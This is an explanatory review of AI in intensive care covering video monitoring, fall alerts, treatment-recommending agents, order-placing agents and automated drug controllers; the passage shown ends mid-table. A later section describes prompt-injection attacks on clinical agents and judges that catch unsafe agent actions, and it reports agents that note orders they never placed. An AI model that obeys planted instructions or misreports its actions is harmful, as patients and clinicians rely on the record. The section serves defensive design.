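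Every hour, a language model receives the 60 minute-by-minute records and a list of the drugs given to the patient. It writes a six-section report with a time for every event. It may note that an arm moved while a sedative was running, but its instructions forbid it from inferring pain, intent or depth of sedation.

These summaries are necessary because the raw video is far too large for a language model. One day from both cameras comes to about 57 million tokens, the small units of input that these models process, and the largest models in the study accept about a million. The agent that answers questions therefore starts from the summaries and opens the video only where it needs to.

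One test question was when a patient had spent about ten minutes alone using a smartphone one evening, and which drug she received within 45 minutes afterwards. An agent could search the action labels for minutes when she was handling an object, read the reports for those hours, check a minute of video to see whether the object was a phone, and look up the drug record. The answer was a nebuliser treatment. The best agent averaged nine such tool calls per question. An agent that reaches the limit of 25 calls has to choose an answer, although in the version for clinicians it may say that the evidence is insufficient.

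### How well TRACER works

The best vision model labeled actions with 84.8% accuracy on 397 test clips. Because most actions are absent from most clips, a program that always gave the more common answer for each action would be 77.7% accurate. The model detected 61.0% of the actions present (its sensitivity, or recall), and 78.3% of the actions it reported were present. To save money, the team labeled the full set of patients with a cheaper model, which detected only 53.3% of the actions present.

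More of the detections would probably be wrong in routine use, because every action is rarer in ordinary ICU video than in the selected clips. The published figures imply that when an action was absent, the best model still reported it about 6% of the time. If the same error rates applied to an action present in 5% of minutes, only about a third of the model's detections of that action would be correct. This is a rough estimate, because error rates differ between actions.

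Random guessing is also too weak a baseline for the score of 76.9% on the 144 multiple-choice questions. The same language model scored 39.3% with no patient data, because some questions are guessable. With access to the health record but no video or reports, it scored 59.6%. The video and the records built from it therefore added about 17 percentage points.

The agent's accuracy varied a lot with the kind of question. It correctly answered 99.2% of the 26 questions that needed only the health record, but 54.5% of the 33 about moments shorter than five minutes. When the team switched the agent to a cheaper model for analyzing video, its score on those brief moments dropped to 35.8%, while its scores on long stretches of video and on the health record barely changed. Its weakness seems to be visual perception more than reasoning. The agent also answered 88.5% of the questions correctly for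 one patient and 68.9% for the other, so its accuracy for a third patient is hard to predict.

Vision-language models also tend to generate plausible but false accounts of what patients do, according to *Logi-PAR* (2026). Durante and colleagues checked 153 claims in ten of TRACER's hourly reports and found support for 84%. Half of the errors concerned timing, but three reports stated that the patient received no drug in an hour when the record shows one. An agent that relied on such a report could wrongly rule out a drug as the cause of a change in behaviour. The researchers compared the reports with the action labels and the drug record, not the video, so a report that repeated a wrong label would still pass.

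The team then looked for signs of delirium, a state of acute confusion common in intensive care. Of 280 patients, 53 had at least one positive delirium test during their stay. Those patients did something purposeful, such as using an everyday object or gesturing, in a median of 5.3% of recorded minutes, compared with 14.6% for the other 227. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

This association does not show that TRACER could warn of delirium early, because the comparison pools each patient's whole stay, including any hours after staff had found the delirium. Patients with delirium also stayed longer (a median of 4.6 days versus 3.1), and a larger share of their sedation assessments showed deep sedation (5.0% versus 2.0%). Sicker and more heavily sedated patients move less whether or not they are delirious. To test for an early warning, researchers would have to compare the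 hours before a patient's first positive delirium test with similar hours before a negative one.

An early warning would be valuable because the quiet form of delirium is the most common in the ICU and the one bedside tests most often miss. For now, the team has designed TRACER to look back over a stay and has deliberately left out continuous alerts because ICUs already have too many alarms.

### A fall alert, from camera to nurse

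*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a fall-prevention system that alerts nurses in a South Korean cancer ward. Colour cameras with fisheye lenses hang from the ceilings of eight shared rooms and send video to a central server. The software reduces each person to a skeleton of joints, works out which patient it is from the location of the beds, and classifies the posture. If a patient is lying or sitting on the floor, squatting, or bending at the waist, the software raises an alert and enlarges the video of that room on a screen at the nurses' station. A nurse looks at the video, decides whether the patient needs help, and if so walks to the bedside.

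In a laboratory test, the system detected 99.7% of falls and generated an alert about a hundredth of a second after detection. The results did not include the false alarm rate. The detection rate means little without it, because software that raised an alert on every frame would detect every fall.

Nurses take far longer to respond than the software does. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) cites an observational study of older alarms, which go off when a patient gets up. Nurses took 65 seconds on average to respond when none was already in the room, and 52% of the alarms were false. An alert sent when a patient is already lying on the floor is too late to prevent the fall and can only shorten the time she spends there.

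Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta, uses lidar from the company VirtuSense to detect movements that come before a fall. Emory Healthcare (2025) says staff get up to 30 seconds' warning, while an automated voice tells the patient to stay in bed. That is less than half the average response time of 65 seconds. Unless a nurse is nearby, preventing the fall may depend on the patient obeying the voice, which a confused patient may not do.

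Each alert also takes a nurse away from something else. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a fictional nurse whose shift combines the experiences of real nurses. She is checking on one patient when a remote nurse, whose name and location she never learns, sends her to another room because someone there may fall.

### Whether the alerts prevent falls

Emory began using AI fall alerts in 32 rooms on one floor of its Midtown hospital in March 2025. It extended the system to five more hospitals after the pilot unit recorded fewer falls and injuries, according to Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026). The article gives no fall rates and describes the pilot as a quality-improvement project whose design cannot separate the effect of the sensor from that of the workflow around it. The Midtown launch also brought in remote nurses to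 handle admission paperwork and discharge teaching, which could have reduced falls even without the lidar sensors by giving bedside nurses more time with patients.

Lee and colleagues matched 3,002 admissions from the two years before the cameras with 3,002 from 2023 and 2024. There were 20 falls before and 17 after, or 1.29 and 1.02 per 1,000 patient-days. After adjustment for patients' risk of falling and other differences, however, the estimated hazard of a fall was higher in the later period, with a hazard ratio of 1.33 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 3.31). Six of the later falls caused injuries, compared with four of the earlier ones.

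These numbers are compatible with a large benefit or considerable harm. A study would need roughly 570 falls for an 80% chance of detecting a reduction as large as the unadjusted one, but this study had 37. Cameras may also make falls look more common because staff notice some that would otherwise go unreported.

The wider evidence is more favourable but mostly weaker in design. *Watching without walls* (Harerimana and Mchunu, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of electronic sitters, a term that covers both AI systems and people who watch several patients remotely by video. The significant reductions in falls ranged from 25% to 79%, but only four of the ten studies that reported on injurious falls found a significant reduction in them. Most of the studies compared a unit before and after it introduced electronic sitters, and most of the systems relied on people to watch the screens.

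A human observer may be better at preventing falls than posture-detecting software because she can notice when a patient starts fiddling with the bed rail. Hospitals can also combine the two. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which remote sitters received AI cues about shifts in patients' balance and falls decreased by 59%.

Studies of more automated systems tend to be small or lack a strong comparison. *AI-based patient monitoring for fall prevention in stroke patients* (Danial, Chow and colleagues, 2025) followed 30 patients in Malaysia without a control group, and one of the researchers works for the company SmartPeep. *Prevention of falls in hospitalized patients* (Gervasi, Perego and colleagues, 2025) was a retrospective study of 362 patients in Italy, and Lee and colleagues count its result as a reduction in falls.

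Before-and-after studies have a further problem if hospitals start with their worst units. Lakeside Hospital chose two units for its pilot because they had recorded the most falls. A unit that has an unusually bad year tends to improve the next year even if nothing changes. Lakeside did run its sensors for three months without sending alerts, a good precaution that provided a baseline measured with the same equipment.

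Randomised trials of camera-based fall alerts are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from Pu and colleagues, who randomised 18 Australian wards to cut back or stop using bed and chair alarms triggered by pressure sensors. Over 157,037 patient-days, they found no clear difference in falls. For wards that cut back, the results ruled out an increase of more than two falls per 1,000 patient-days, the margin the hospitals had agreed in advance. For wards that tried to stop using alarms, the results were too uncertain to rule out a larger increase, but patients there reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less often.

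Cameras might do better than pressure pads if they give earlier warnings or fewer false ones. But the trial gives good reason not to assume that alerts prevent falls, and it shows that hospitals can randomise wards to find out. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Predictive Analytics and Computer Visualization Enhances Patient Safety to Prevent Falls* would compare camera alerts, alerts based on health records, both together, and usual care. It would assign one unit to each without randomisation, so differences between the units could explain any difference in results. A 2025 copy of the registry entry lists the study as not yet recruiting.

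### Blocked views, darkness and crowded rooms

Fall-detection software often exceeds 90% accuracy, but Lee and colleagues caution that most of these results come from laboratories. On a ward, a curtain, a meal table or a nurse can hide the patient.

TRACER's test conditions were also unusually favourable. Of 1,787 patients who met the clinical criteria, the Stanford team excluded 782 because the footage from the two cameras was incomplete, 181 because the cameras did not centre on the bed, and 544 because they had stayed in a room without two cameras or had moved between rooms. That left 280 patients, about one in six. A hospital that wanted to use such a system on everyone would also have to handle the kinds of cases the team excluded.

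TRACER is also poor at detecting when the patient isn't clearly visible. In a sample of 13,254 minutes from the patient recordings, the vision model never returned "unable to identify". The patient is unlikely to have been clearly visible in all of them, so the model probably returned "no" when the view was unclear. Even when the model does return "unable to identify", TRACER stores it as "no". A clinician who reads only the action labels therefore can't distinguish a patient lying still from one who is hidden.

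Patients with delirium had someone touching them or using a device on them in a median of 42% of minutes, compared with 35% for the others. A person leaning over the bed can hide the patient's hands, so the extra contact could account for some of the gap in purposeful activity, though it is too small to explain most of it.

Darkness is mainly a problem for ordinary colour cameras, because depth cameras, lidar and radar emit their own signal and thermal cameras detect heat. The Stanford team included clips from different times of day but reported the model's accuracy by action, not by lighting, so its performance at night is unclear.

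Software also has to identify the people in a crowded room. Under TRACER's instructions, a touch by anyone other than the patient counts as clinician contact, so a daughter who holds her father's hand adds to his recorded time with clinicians. Software that identifies patients by their beds, as in the Korean ward, could misidentify a patient who walks over to talk to a neighbour.

Average accuracy can hide poor results for some patients. Software trained mostly on the postures of healthy adults may misread someone with an amputated leg or a severe tremor. Speech systems have a similar weakness. In Wells and Park's composite, an AI nurse on a screen cannot understand an older man's accent. Durante and colleagues call fairness a prerequisite for deployment but did not examine it. Their 397 clips come from only 26 stays, too few to compare many groups of patients. The Korean ward generally did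 not admit people with substantial cognitive impairment or limited mobility, so its results provide little evidence about many of the patients most likely to fall.

### Privacy for patients and visitors

To protect privacy, the Korean hospital blurs the video, and blurs it further when staff close the curtains for a procedure. It records no sound, keeps the server on a separate network and deletes recordings after one day. Patients give written consent on admission. The hospital also puts no cameras in bathrooms, so the system cannot detect falls there. *Research of Fall Detection and Fall Prevention Technologies* suggests lidar for bathrooms because it does not use a camera.

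Consent is harder to obtain from the people who may need monitoring most. Harerimana and Mchunu single out patients with cognitive impairment, who may not understand what they are agreeing to. Visitors usually sign nothing at all, yet the cameras record them too. Some of TRACER's test questions ask when family members entered the room or whether the patient was talking to a visitor, so anyone who can query the system could learn who came and when. (The cameras also record staff, which raises separate questions about monitoring at work.)

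Processing data on the device reduces the risk. A sensor with its own processor can analyse movement in the room, send only an alert, and discard the rest. This leaves no recording to steal or misuse, but a nurse also cannot check the video to see whether the alert is real. TRACER could not work this way because it needs days of stored, detailed video to answer new questions about a patient's stay.

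A model can memorise parts of its training data, so a hospital cannot safely share one that it trained on its patients' data. The Stanford team avoided this problem by not training on patient data, and it has released TRACER's instructions and code, which contain no patient data, for other hospitals to use. But the patients' video still went to Google's Gemini models, under a data use agreement that does not allow any other company's proprietary models to process it.

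A hospital could avoid this by running an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own computers, but it would currently lose a lot of accuracy. The best open-weight vision model in the action test detected 34.8% of the actions present, compared with 61.0% for the best Gemini model. Its overall accuracy of 79.7% was only two percentage points better than always giving the more common answer. The team tested only small open-weight models on this task, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, so a larger one might narrow the gap.

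## Language-model agents that recommend treatment in intensive care

TRACER answers questions about an ICU stay after it is over. An agent that recommends treatment has to work during the stay, when the record may already hold thousands of entries and nobody knows how the patient will respond to the next drug. *RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on this task using the records of 94 past stays, so the models' advice did not affect any patient's treatment.

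### Reading a record that grows for days

A language model retains nothing between calls, so other software has to assemble the text it reads each time. The simplest choice is to include the patient's whole history. In RealICU, this averaged about 37,000 tokens per prediction, and a few stays lasted more than 1,800 hours, so the computation required grows quickly. Models also tend to miss details in very long texts.

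Including only the last 30 minutes reduces the average to about 2,100 tokens, but leaves out earlier events, such as a bad reaction to a drug yesterday. Retrieval adds earlier passages found by a search. Shen and colleagues retrieved the five half-hours whose text most resembled the current one, which can miss an important event, such as an allergic reaction, if it is unlike what is happening now. A fourth method is to have a model summarise the record in blocks of a few hours, but the summaries may omit or misstate something.

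Shen and colleagues' agent, ICU-Evo, keeps recent entries, summaries and other kinds of notes in five memories. The examples below come from the fourth day of one patient's stay. The patient has Eisenmenger syndrome, in which blood bypasses the lungs through a heart defect, so their blood oxygen saturation is always low.

| Memory | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Working | The latest raw entries | Drank 300 ml of water; weighs 51.8 kg |
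| Trend | The course of vital signs and laboratory values | Saturation averaged 90% over 88 hours, with a low of 77% |
| Critical events | A permanent log of turning points | Saturation of 77% on pure oxygen, three days earlier |
| Trajectory | A short account of each block of hours | Stable, with saturation of 88% to 94% on a low flow of oxygen |
| Insight | Hypotheses about how this patient differs from most | Low saturation does not improve with high-flow oxygen or diuretics |

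A program with fixed rules updates the first two memories every half hour. Every six hours, a language model writes the next two. Another call to the model proposes hypotheses, gathers evidence for and against each, and keeps those with more evidence for than against. A final call reads all five memories and makes the recommendations. In notation,

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ) and yₜ = f(Mₜ, c),

where Mₜ is the memory, xₜ the new entries, c fixed background such as age and allergies, and yₜ the output. The memory plays the role of the estimate bₜ in the general description of a clinical agent. The agent's own last action does not appear because ICU-Evo only recommends. Whatever the staff did arrives as new entries in the record.

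### An answer key written with hindsight

Many ICU benchmarks score a model by whether it recommends what the clinicians did. But those clinicians had incomplete information, and some of their decisions turned out badly. A model can therefore lose marks for avoiding their mistakes.

Shen and colleagues instead asked five senior ICU physicians to read the full record of each stay, including what happened afterwards, and judge what should have been done. The physicians rated 72% of 2,196 recorded actions as best practice, 22% as acceptable and 5.2% as potentially harmful. One in ten of the half-hour windows they reviewed contained a potentially harmful action.

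Because of hindsight bias, a physician who knows that a patient later bled will probably judge a recommendation to give a blood thinner more harshly than she would have at the time. An agent can therefore lose marks for a recommendation that was reasonable given the data available then.

The stays came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified hospital records, and the researchers balanced them by length and by whether the patient survived. They sampled about ten windows per stay, mostly busy ones. At least two physicians labelled each window independently, and the researchers dropped windows on which the physicians disagreed, which left 930. The labels cover four tasks:

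- whether the patient is improving, stable or deteriorating;
- which acute problems need attention;
- which actions would help within the next hour;
- which actions to avoid in this particular patient, called red flags.

The agent attempts the first three and may recommend up to five actions. The red flags serve as a check on those recommendations, through a measure called the harmful recommendation rate:

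HRR = (1/N) × Σₛ (hₛ / nₛ).

Here N is the number of stays, nₛ the number of recommendations the agent made during stay s, and hₛ the number of those that matched a red flag. If an agent makes 50 recommendations during a stay and 10 match a red flag, the rate for that stay is 0.20. Every stay counts equally, regardless of its length.

Physicians' time is expensive, so the researchers also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same hindsight and had it label 11,862 windows. Its labels agreed closely with the physicians' on the windows that both had labelled.

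### More useful recommendations, and more harmful ones

The central result concerns GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The hit rate is the share of windows in which at least one of the agent's recommendations matched an action the physicians endorsed.

| What GPT-5.4 read | Hit rate for useful actions | Harmful recommendation rate |
|---|---|---|
| The current half hour | 0.380 | 0.165 |
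| The whole history | 0.404 | 0.298 |
| The current half hour and five retrieved ones | 0.480 | 0.234 |
| ICU-Evo's five memories | 0.676 | 0.473 |

Structured memory raised the hit rate to 0.676, from 0.480 with retrieval, but the harmful rate doubled. Taken at face value, nearly half of the recommendations from the agent with structured memory were ones to avoid. Shen and colleagues sorted 394 harmful recommendations by type. The largest group (135) concerned blood pressure and the drugs that raise it, followed by fluids and diuretics (64), blood thinners (54), and ventilation and sedation (53).

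Their explanation is that an agent recognises part of a syndrome and proposes the whole standard treatment before ruling out reasons not to give it. In one example, a 55-year-old woman had bleeding around the brain and dangerously high pressure inside her skull. Doctors often treat this with mannitol or concentrated salt solution, which draw water out of the brain. By day eight her blood sodium was already far too high, at 155 mEq/L, so the physicians flagged further routine doses as dangerous. ICU-Evo recommended them anyway. Its insight memory contained advice to treat pressure spikes early and aggressively, and its trend memory contained nothing about her sodium.

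The pattern is plausible, but the figure of 0.473 is probably wrong. The paper reports GPT-5.4's results for the five most common disease groups, which account for 77 of the 94 stays. With structured memory, the harmful rate in those groups ranged from 0.104 to 0.182. Even if every recommendation in the other 17 stays had been harmful, the overall rate would be about 0.30.

The count of 394 harmful recommendations also suggests that 47.3% is not the share of all recommendations that were harmful. If it were, the agent would have made about 830 recommendations in 930 windows, or fewer than one per window, yet the two examples printed in the paper contain four and five. The 47.3% may measure something else, such as the share of windows with a harmful recommendation. Gemini's overall results have a similar problem, because its hit rate of 0.676 is identical to GPT-5.4's and higher than its own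 rate in any of the five disease groups.

Averaged over the 77 stays, GPT-5.4's rate of harmful recommendations was about 0.14 with structured memory and 0.13 with retrieval. On the larger set that Gemini labelled, GPT-5.4's rate was 0.096 with retrieval and 0.090 with structured memory, but the other two models' rates were higher with structured memory, rising from 0.073 to 0.087 for Gemini and from 0.225 to 0.292 for the open-weight Qwen3-235B. Better memory clearly helps an agent find useful actions but does not make it safer, and it is unclear whether it makes the agent much more dangerous. One harmful recommendation in seven would still be far too many for an agent that acted without review.

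These rates are not directly comparable with the 5.2% of clinicians' actions that the physicians judged potentially harmful, because the physicians assessed those actions one by one, while software scored the agents by matching text. The benchmark also has no human score, because nobody asked physicians to make live recommendations under the same conditions.

The agents also did badly at the simplest task, judging the patient's condition. The physicians judged patients stable in 63% of windows, so a program that always answered "stable" would be right 63% of the time. The best agent was right in 45.9% of windows, and GPT-5.4 with structured memory was right in 31.2%. The agents could also answer "insufficient data", which may explain part of the shortfall.

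### Clinging to an early interpretation

The second failure Shen and colleagues describe is anchoring, in which an agent keeps relying on an early assessment of the patient as the evidence changes. Their example is the patient with Eisenmenger syndrome. On the fourth day, the data for the current half hour contained only a drink of water and a weight, and the physicians judged the patient stable. ICU-Evo still recommended adjusting norepinephrine, reducing diuretics, checking potassium and keeping oxygen saturation within a target range. Its insight memory was still carrying forward the oxygen crisis from three days earlier.

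The stored hypothesis was probably true, since extra oxygen has little effect on blood that bypasses the lungs. But it kept the agent focused on a problem that no longer needed urgent treatment. ICU-Evo weighs the evidence for and against a hypothesis, but a well-supported hypothesis may no longer be relevant.

When Shen and colleagues removed the insight memory from the version that runs on Qwen3-235B, the hit rate for useful actions rose from 0.526 to 0.601. They conclude that the insights were misleading the agent. But removing the trend, critical-event or trajectory memory also raised the hit rate, to between 0.557 and 0.595, so the test gives little reason to single out the insights. They ran each configuration only once, so some of these differences may be noise.

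### Whether opposite actions can count as the same

All these scores depend on deciding when two pieces of free text describe the same action. RealICU uses a language model called PubMedBERT to convert each phrase into a list of numbers, and counts two phrases as a match if the cosine similarity between their lists is at least 0.5. An intensive care specialist labelled 100 pairs of phrases to set this threshold. At 0.5, the software found 92% of the true matches and produced no false matches.

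This test is weak if most of the non-matching pairs were about different subjects, and the paper does not say that any were opposites. Methods of this kind often give high similarity ratings to opposites such as "start heparin" and "stop heparin", which share a topic and most of their words.

The paper's own examples suggest that the software wrongly counts some recommendations as matching a red flag. For the patient with Eisenmenger syndrome, the physicians' red flag was raising oxygen until saturation exceeded 95%. ICU-Evo recommended something close to the opposite, a target of 88% to 92% with a warning against giving too much oxygen, but the software counted this as a match. The recommendation did depart from the physicians' advice to give oxygen only if saturation fell below 85% or symptoms appeared.

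False matches can also make an agent look better. For the woman with bleeding around the brain, the physicians listed two useful actions: controlling her temperature and monitoring her respiratory secretions. The software gave ICU-Evo credit for recommending a different action, giving norepinephrine to maintain blood flow to the brain.

These errors alone could produce part of the trade-off. An agent with a better memory writes more about the patient's actual problems, so its recommendations resemble more entries on both lists, whether or not they propose the listed actions. Physicians could check this by rereading the 394 harmful recommendations and counting how many actually propose the flagged action.

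Newer models might also do better. Shen and colleagues list only the original three models on the benchmark's project page, and OpenAI and Google have since released new generations. But newer models are not better at every clinical task. On a test of clinical paperwork by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, GPT-6 Astra scored 87.9%, about the same as the much older GPT-5.1 (88.1%).

### Agents that write to the record

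ICU-Evo produces text for a clinician to read. Other agents send requests to the record system to order a test, prescribe a drug or refer a patient. Their autonomy depends on whether the system carries out a request at once or holds it as a draft until a doctor signs it.

*MedAgentBench* (2025) introduced what it calls the first benchmark of agents working in a medical record system. The benchmark contains the records of 100 patients and 300 tasks, such as looking up a laboratory result or ordering potassium. The best of the 12 models in the original test completed 69.67% of the tasks, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*. A later version of the agent reached 91% with GPT-4.1, according to *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026). Its developers had added better tools and, according to *Medmarks* (2026),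 a memory that stores a new instruction after each failure. The tasks follow only ten templates, so an instruction stored after one failure probably helps with many other tasks in the test, and the agent might do worse on unfamiliar work.

When an agent places an order, MedAgentBench checks that the request is readable and reports success, but never carries out the order. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same order to the actual record server at two addresses that agents had used. The server accepted the order at one address and rejected it at the other, but the benchmark would have reported success for both. A hospital agent that received such a false confirmation would have no reason to try again, and the patient would go without the ordered test.

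One study ran 50 tasks five times each with identical inputs. With a setting that adds randomness, the model Llama 3.1 8B placed orders in 43 of the tasks, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks it ordered something in some runs and nothing in others. In 28 it changed clinical content, such as the test, a recorded value or the dose. The study used only two small models that run on a single consumer graphics card, so it provides little evidence of how often the best models give inconsistent orders.

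*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on harder work. The researchers adapted 100 tasks from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists, and used a record server that saves orders so they could check what the agent had changed. The tasks take 27 tool calls on average. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46% of the tasks in a single attempt and 28% on all three attempts.

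Each task has six or seven requirements, and an agent passes only if it meets all of them. If the requirements were independent, a 46% success rate would mean that GPT-5.5 met about 89% of them. Its mistakes were mostly omissions, such as a missing dose or monitoring plan, and it rarely reached an outright wrong conclusion. The most common failure in carrying out actions was writing the correct action in the note but never placing the order. A doctor who read only the note would think the order had been placed.

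Agents can also reach a correct answer without investigating the case properly. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 patient cases and found that all of them committed to an answer more often than the evidence allowed. The best accuracy was 76.1%, according to Scale Labs, the company behind the benchmark. Accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points when correct answers counted only if the agent had investigated the case properly.

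Heidi, a company whose software writes notes by listening to consultations, launched agents in October 2026 that also carry out tasks. *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the agents can prepare charts for the day's patients, search a practice's whole patient list for overdue tests, and work across calendars, record systems and email. The agents present drafts for a clinician to approve. The ten million in the headline is the number of tasks that note-taking software identifies each week, not the number the new agents have completed. The article gives no error rates.

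No published trial appears to have tested a language-model agent that recommends treatment or places orders during the actual care of ICU patients. The evidence comes from past patient records and simulated systems, so the effect of these agents on patients is unknown.

### Limits on what an agent can change

Filing something in the wrong patient's record is one of the most dangerous errors an agent can make, because everyone who reads the record may act on it. *Clinical Agents Don’t Care*, a preprint from October 2025, tested whether six models would detect such a mix-up. Each agent had to copy diagnosis codes from ten visits by one patient, and could write "UNKNOWN" if unsure. The researchers replaced the identifying details of one visit with another patient's. GPT-4.1 flagged the mismatch in 17.4% of runs and never flagged subtler changes, such as one wrong digit in the record number.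 These models are now old, but a hospital does not need to rely on a model for this, because a few lines of ordinary code can compare the identifiers on every document with those on the open chart and stop if they differ.

As a second barrier, the record system can give an agent a credential that works for only one patient's chart and reject requests that name anyone else. CliniCARE-Bench restricts its tools this way. Such a limit is harder to apply to an agent that searches a clinic's whole patient list, but the software can still start a separate agent for each patient. Using separate agents may also improve accuracy. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) found that a single agent's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 16.6% as the number of tasks in a batch rose from 5 to 80. When a coordinating agent gave each task to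 a separate worker, accuracy fell only from 90.6% to 65.3%.

If an agent sends a drug order and receives no reply, it cannot tell whether the order failed or only the confirmation was lost. If it sends the order again, the patient may get two doses. Software can prevent this by attaching a unique number to each intended order, so that the server ignores a second request with the same number. The agent may also repeat an order that a doctor placed a minute earlier. To prevent this, the server can check for active orders for the same drug before it accepts a new one.

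Stale data cause a related error. Suppose an agent reads a low potassium result at 6:00 and orders a replacement dose at 8:00, but a nurse already gave one at 7:00. A second dose could raise the patient's potassium enough to disturb her heart rhythm. The record system can require the agent to reread the result and the list of recent doses immediately before it orders, and refuse the order if the result is too old. *MedCache* (2026) proposes giving the agent a memory designed to track which facts are still valid, and tests it on 188 questions about 91 patients.

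The timing of a check also matters. In a constructed example from *ATBench* (2026), a user tells an agent to record a positive COVID-19 result. The system saves the change and only then reports that the result is unverified and that the laboratory's own record is negative. A check before saving would have kept the error out of the record.

Documents can also contain instructions planted to manipulate the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence in a referral letter as if its operator had written it. *MPIB* (2026) includes a poisoned update to a clinical guideline among its test cases. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) groups 40 attacks, delivered through documents and record fields, by goal: 16 tried to change a diagnosis, 14 to extract private data or hidden instructions,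 5 to make the agent use a tool, and 5 to replace its output.

No known training method makes a model reliably immune to such attacks, so it is safer to limit what a deceived agent can do. An agent that summarises outside letters doesn't need permission to prescribe, and it may not need to see names and addresses. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) examines how often agents open protected patient information without revealing it in their answers, so that checking the answers alone would miss it. Removing the tool that opens this information is safer than telling the agent not to use it, because an injected instruction can override that prohibition.

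The system can require a person's approval for actions that remain risky. *ClinGuard* (2026) describes a design in which the agent's orders appear as drafts in the clinician's usual ordering screen, and higher-risk actions need a signature. This protects patients only to the extent that staff read what they sign, which they may not do when busy or tired.

A hospital can also have software review each action an agent takes. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, copied correct agent runs from MedAgentBench tasks, inserted one error into each copy, and measured how many of the 416 errors different reviewers caught. The AI judges were six open-weight language models that read the whole run.

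| Inserted error | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but never taken | 100% | 100% | 90% |
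| Wrong test, drug or referral code | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The benchmark's grader has the correct answers, which a hospital would not have. It still passed all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a required laboratory check, because the final order was right. The rules and the judges complement each other, and together they caught 97% of the errors. MedGemma, the only medically tuned judge, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none.

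Like sepsis alerts, the judges' warnings are more often false when the problem they are meant to detect is rare. Ghafouri calculates that only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of an agent's runs contained an error, and 63% would be correct if 5% did.

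## Automatic control of drugs and ventilation

Language-model agents mostly propose treatments or draft orders for someone to sign. Some devices already change a patient's treatment without approval for each change, but they are usually much simpler, and many contain no machine learning. An engineer writes a formula that turns the latest measurement into a dose, and a pump or ventilator applies the result within seconds. Researchers have also tried to learn dosing rules from hospital records, but the evidence for those rules is so far much weaker.

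### How a controller sets a dose

Many closed-loop devices use a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a design that dates from the early twentieth century and is common in ships and factories. If e(t) is the error, meaning the target minus the measured value, the controller sets the drug rate u(t) to

u(t) = K₁ · e(t) + K₂ · ∫ e(t) dt + K₃ · de(t)/dt.

The proportional term responds to the current error. The integral term adds up past errors, so it keeps growing while the pressure is too low. It also supplies the steady dose that a patient needs once the error is zero. The derivative term responds to how quickly the error is changing. The constants K₁, K₂ and K₃, called gains, set how much each term contributes to the dose.

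Suppose a controller adjusts norepinephrine once a minute to hold a mean pressure of 65 mm Hg, with invented gains of 0.004, 0.001 and 0.003. The pressure has just dropped from 61 to 59, so the error has grown from 4 to 6. All rates are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

| Term | Calculation | Contribution to the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.004 × 6 | 0.024 |
| Integral | 0.080 from earlier errors + 0.001 × 6 | 0.086 |
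| Derivative | 0.003 × (6 − 4) | 0.006 |
| New rate | Sum of the three terms | 0.116 |

The pump has been running at about 0.10, so the controller raises the rate by roughly a sixth. A minute later it takes a new reading and repeats the calculation.

Choosing the gains is difficult because norepinephrine takes a minute or two to have its full effect. If the gains are too high, the controller keeps raising the infusion rate before the earlier increase has raised the blood pressure, overshoots the target, and then cuts the rate too far. If they are too low, the patient's blood pressure stays low for longer. Patients also differ in their sensitivity to the drug, so gains that suit one patient may make another's pressure swing up and down.

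Model predictive control handles the delay explicitly. The controller contains equations for how the body distributes a drug and responds to it. It simulates possible dose sequences over the next few minutes and picks the one that keeps the predicted value closest to the target. It gives only the first dose in that sequence, then starts again with the next measurement. *MPC for tracking for anesthesia dynamics* (2025) applies this approach to anaesthesia. The equations may fit an unusual patient badly, which would make the predictions less accurate.

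### What a wrong reading does

An arterial catheter transmits pressure through a fluid-filled tube to a sensor, which must be level with the heart. Suppose a patient's true pressure is steady at 65 mm Hg and the pump is giving 0.080. A nurse lowers the bed by 20 cm, but the sensor stays clamped to its pole. The reading falls by about 15 mm Hg, to 50, although the patient's true pressure hasn't changed.

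At the next step the proportional term contributes 0.060, the integral term 0.095 and the derivative term 0.045. The controller sets a rate of 0.200, two and a half times the correct dose. If nobody intervenes, it will keep adjusting until the monitor shows 65. The true pressure will then be 80, high enough to risk bleeding after heart surgery.

Limiting how fast the rate can change reduces the damage. With a limit of 0.020 per minute, the rate after the first minute is 0.100 instead of 0.200. A ceiling on the rate also bounds the worst case. But while either limit holds the rate down, the integral term keeps adding up error, so the controller may keep the dose high for several minutes after the reading returns to normal. Engineers call this windup and prevent it by freezing the integral term whenever the rate reaches a limit.

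Limits only slow the error down. To detect it, the software has to check the signal.

| Fault | Effect on the reading | Controller's response | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
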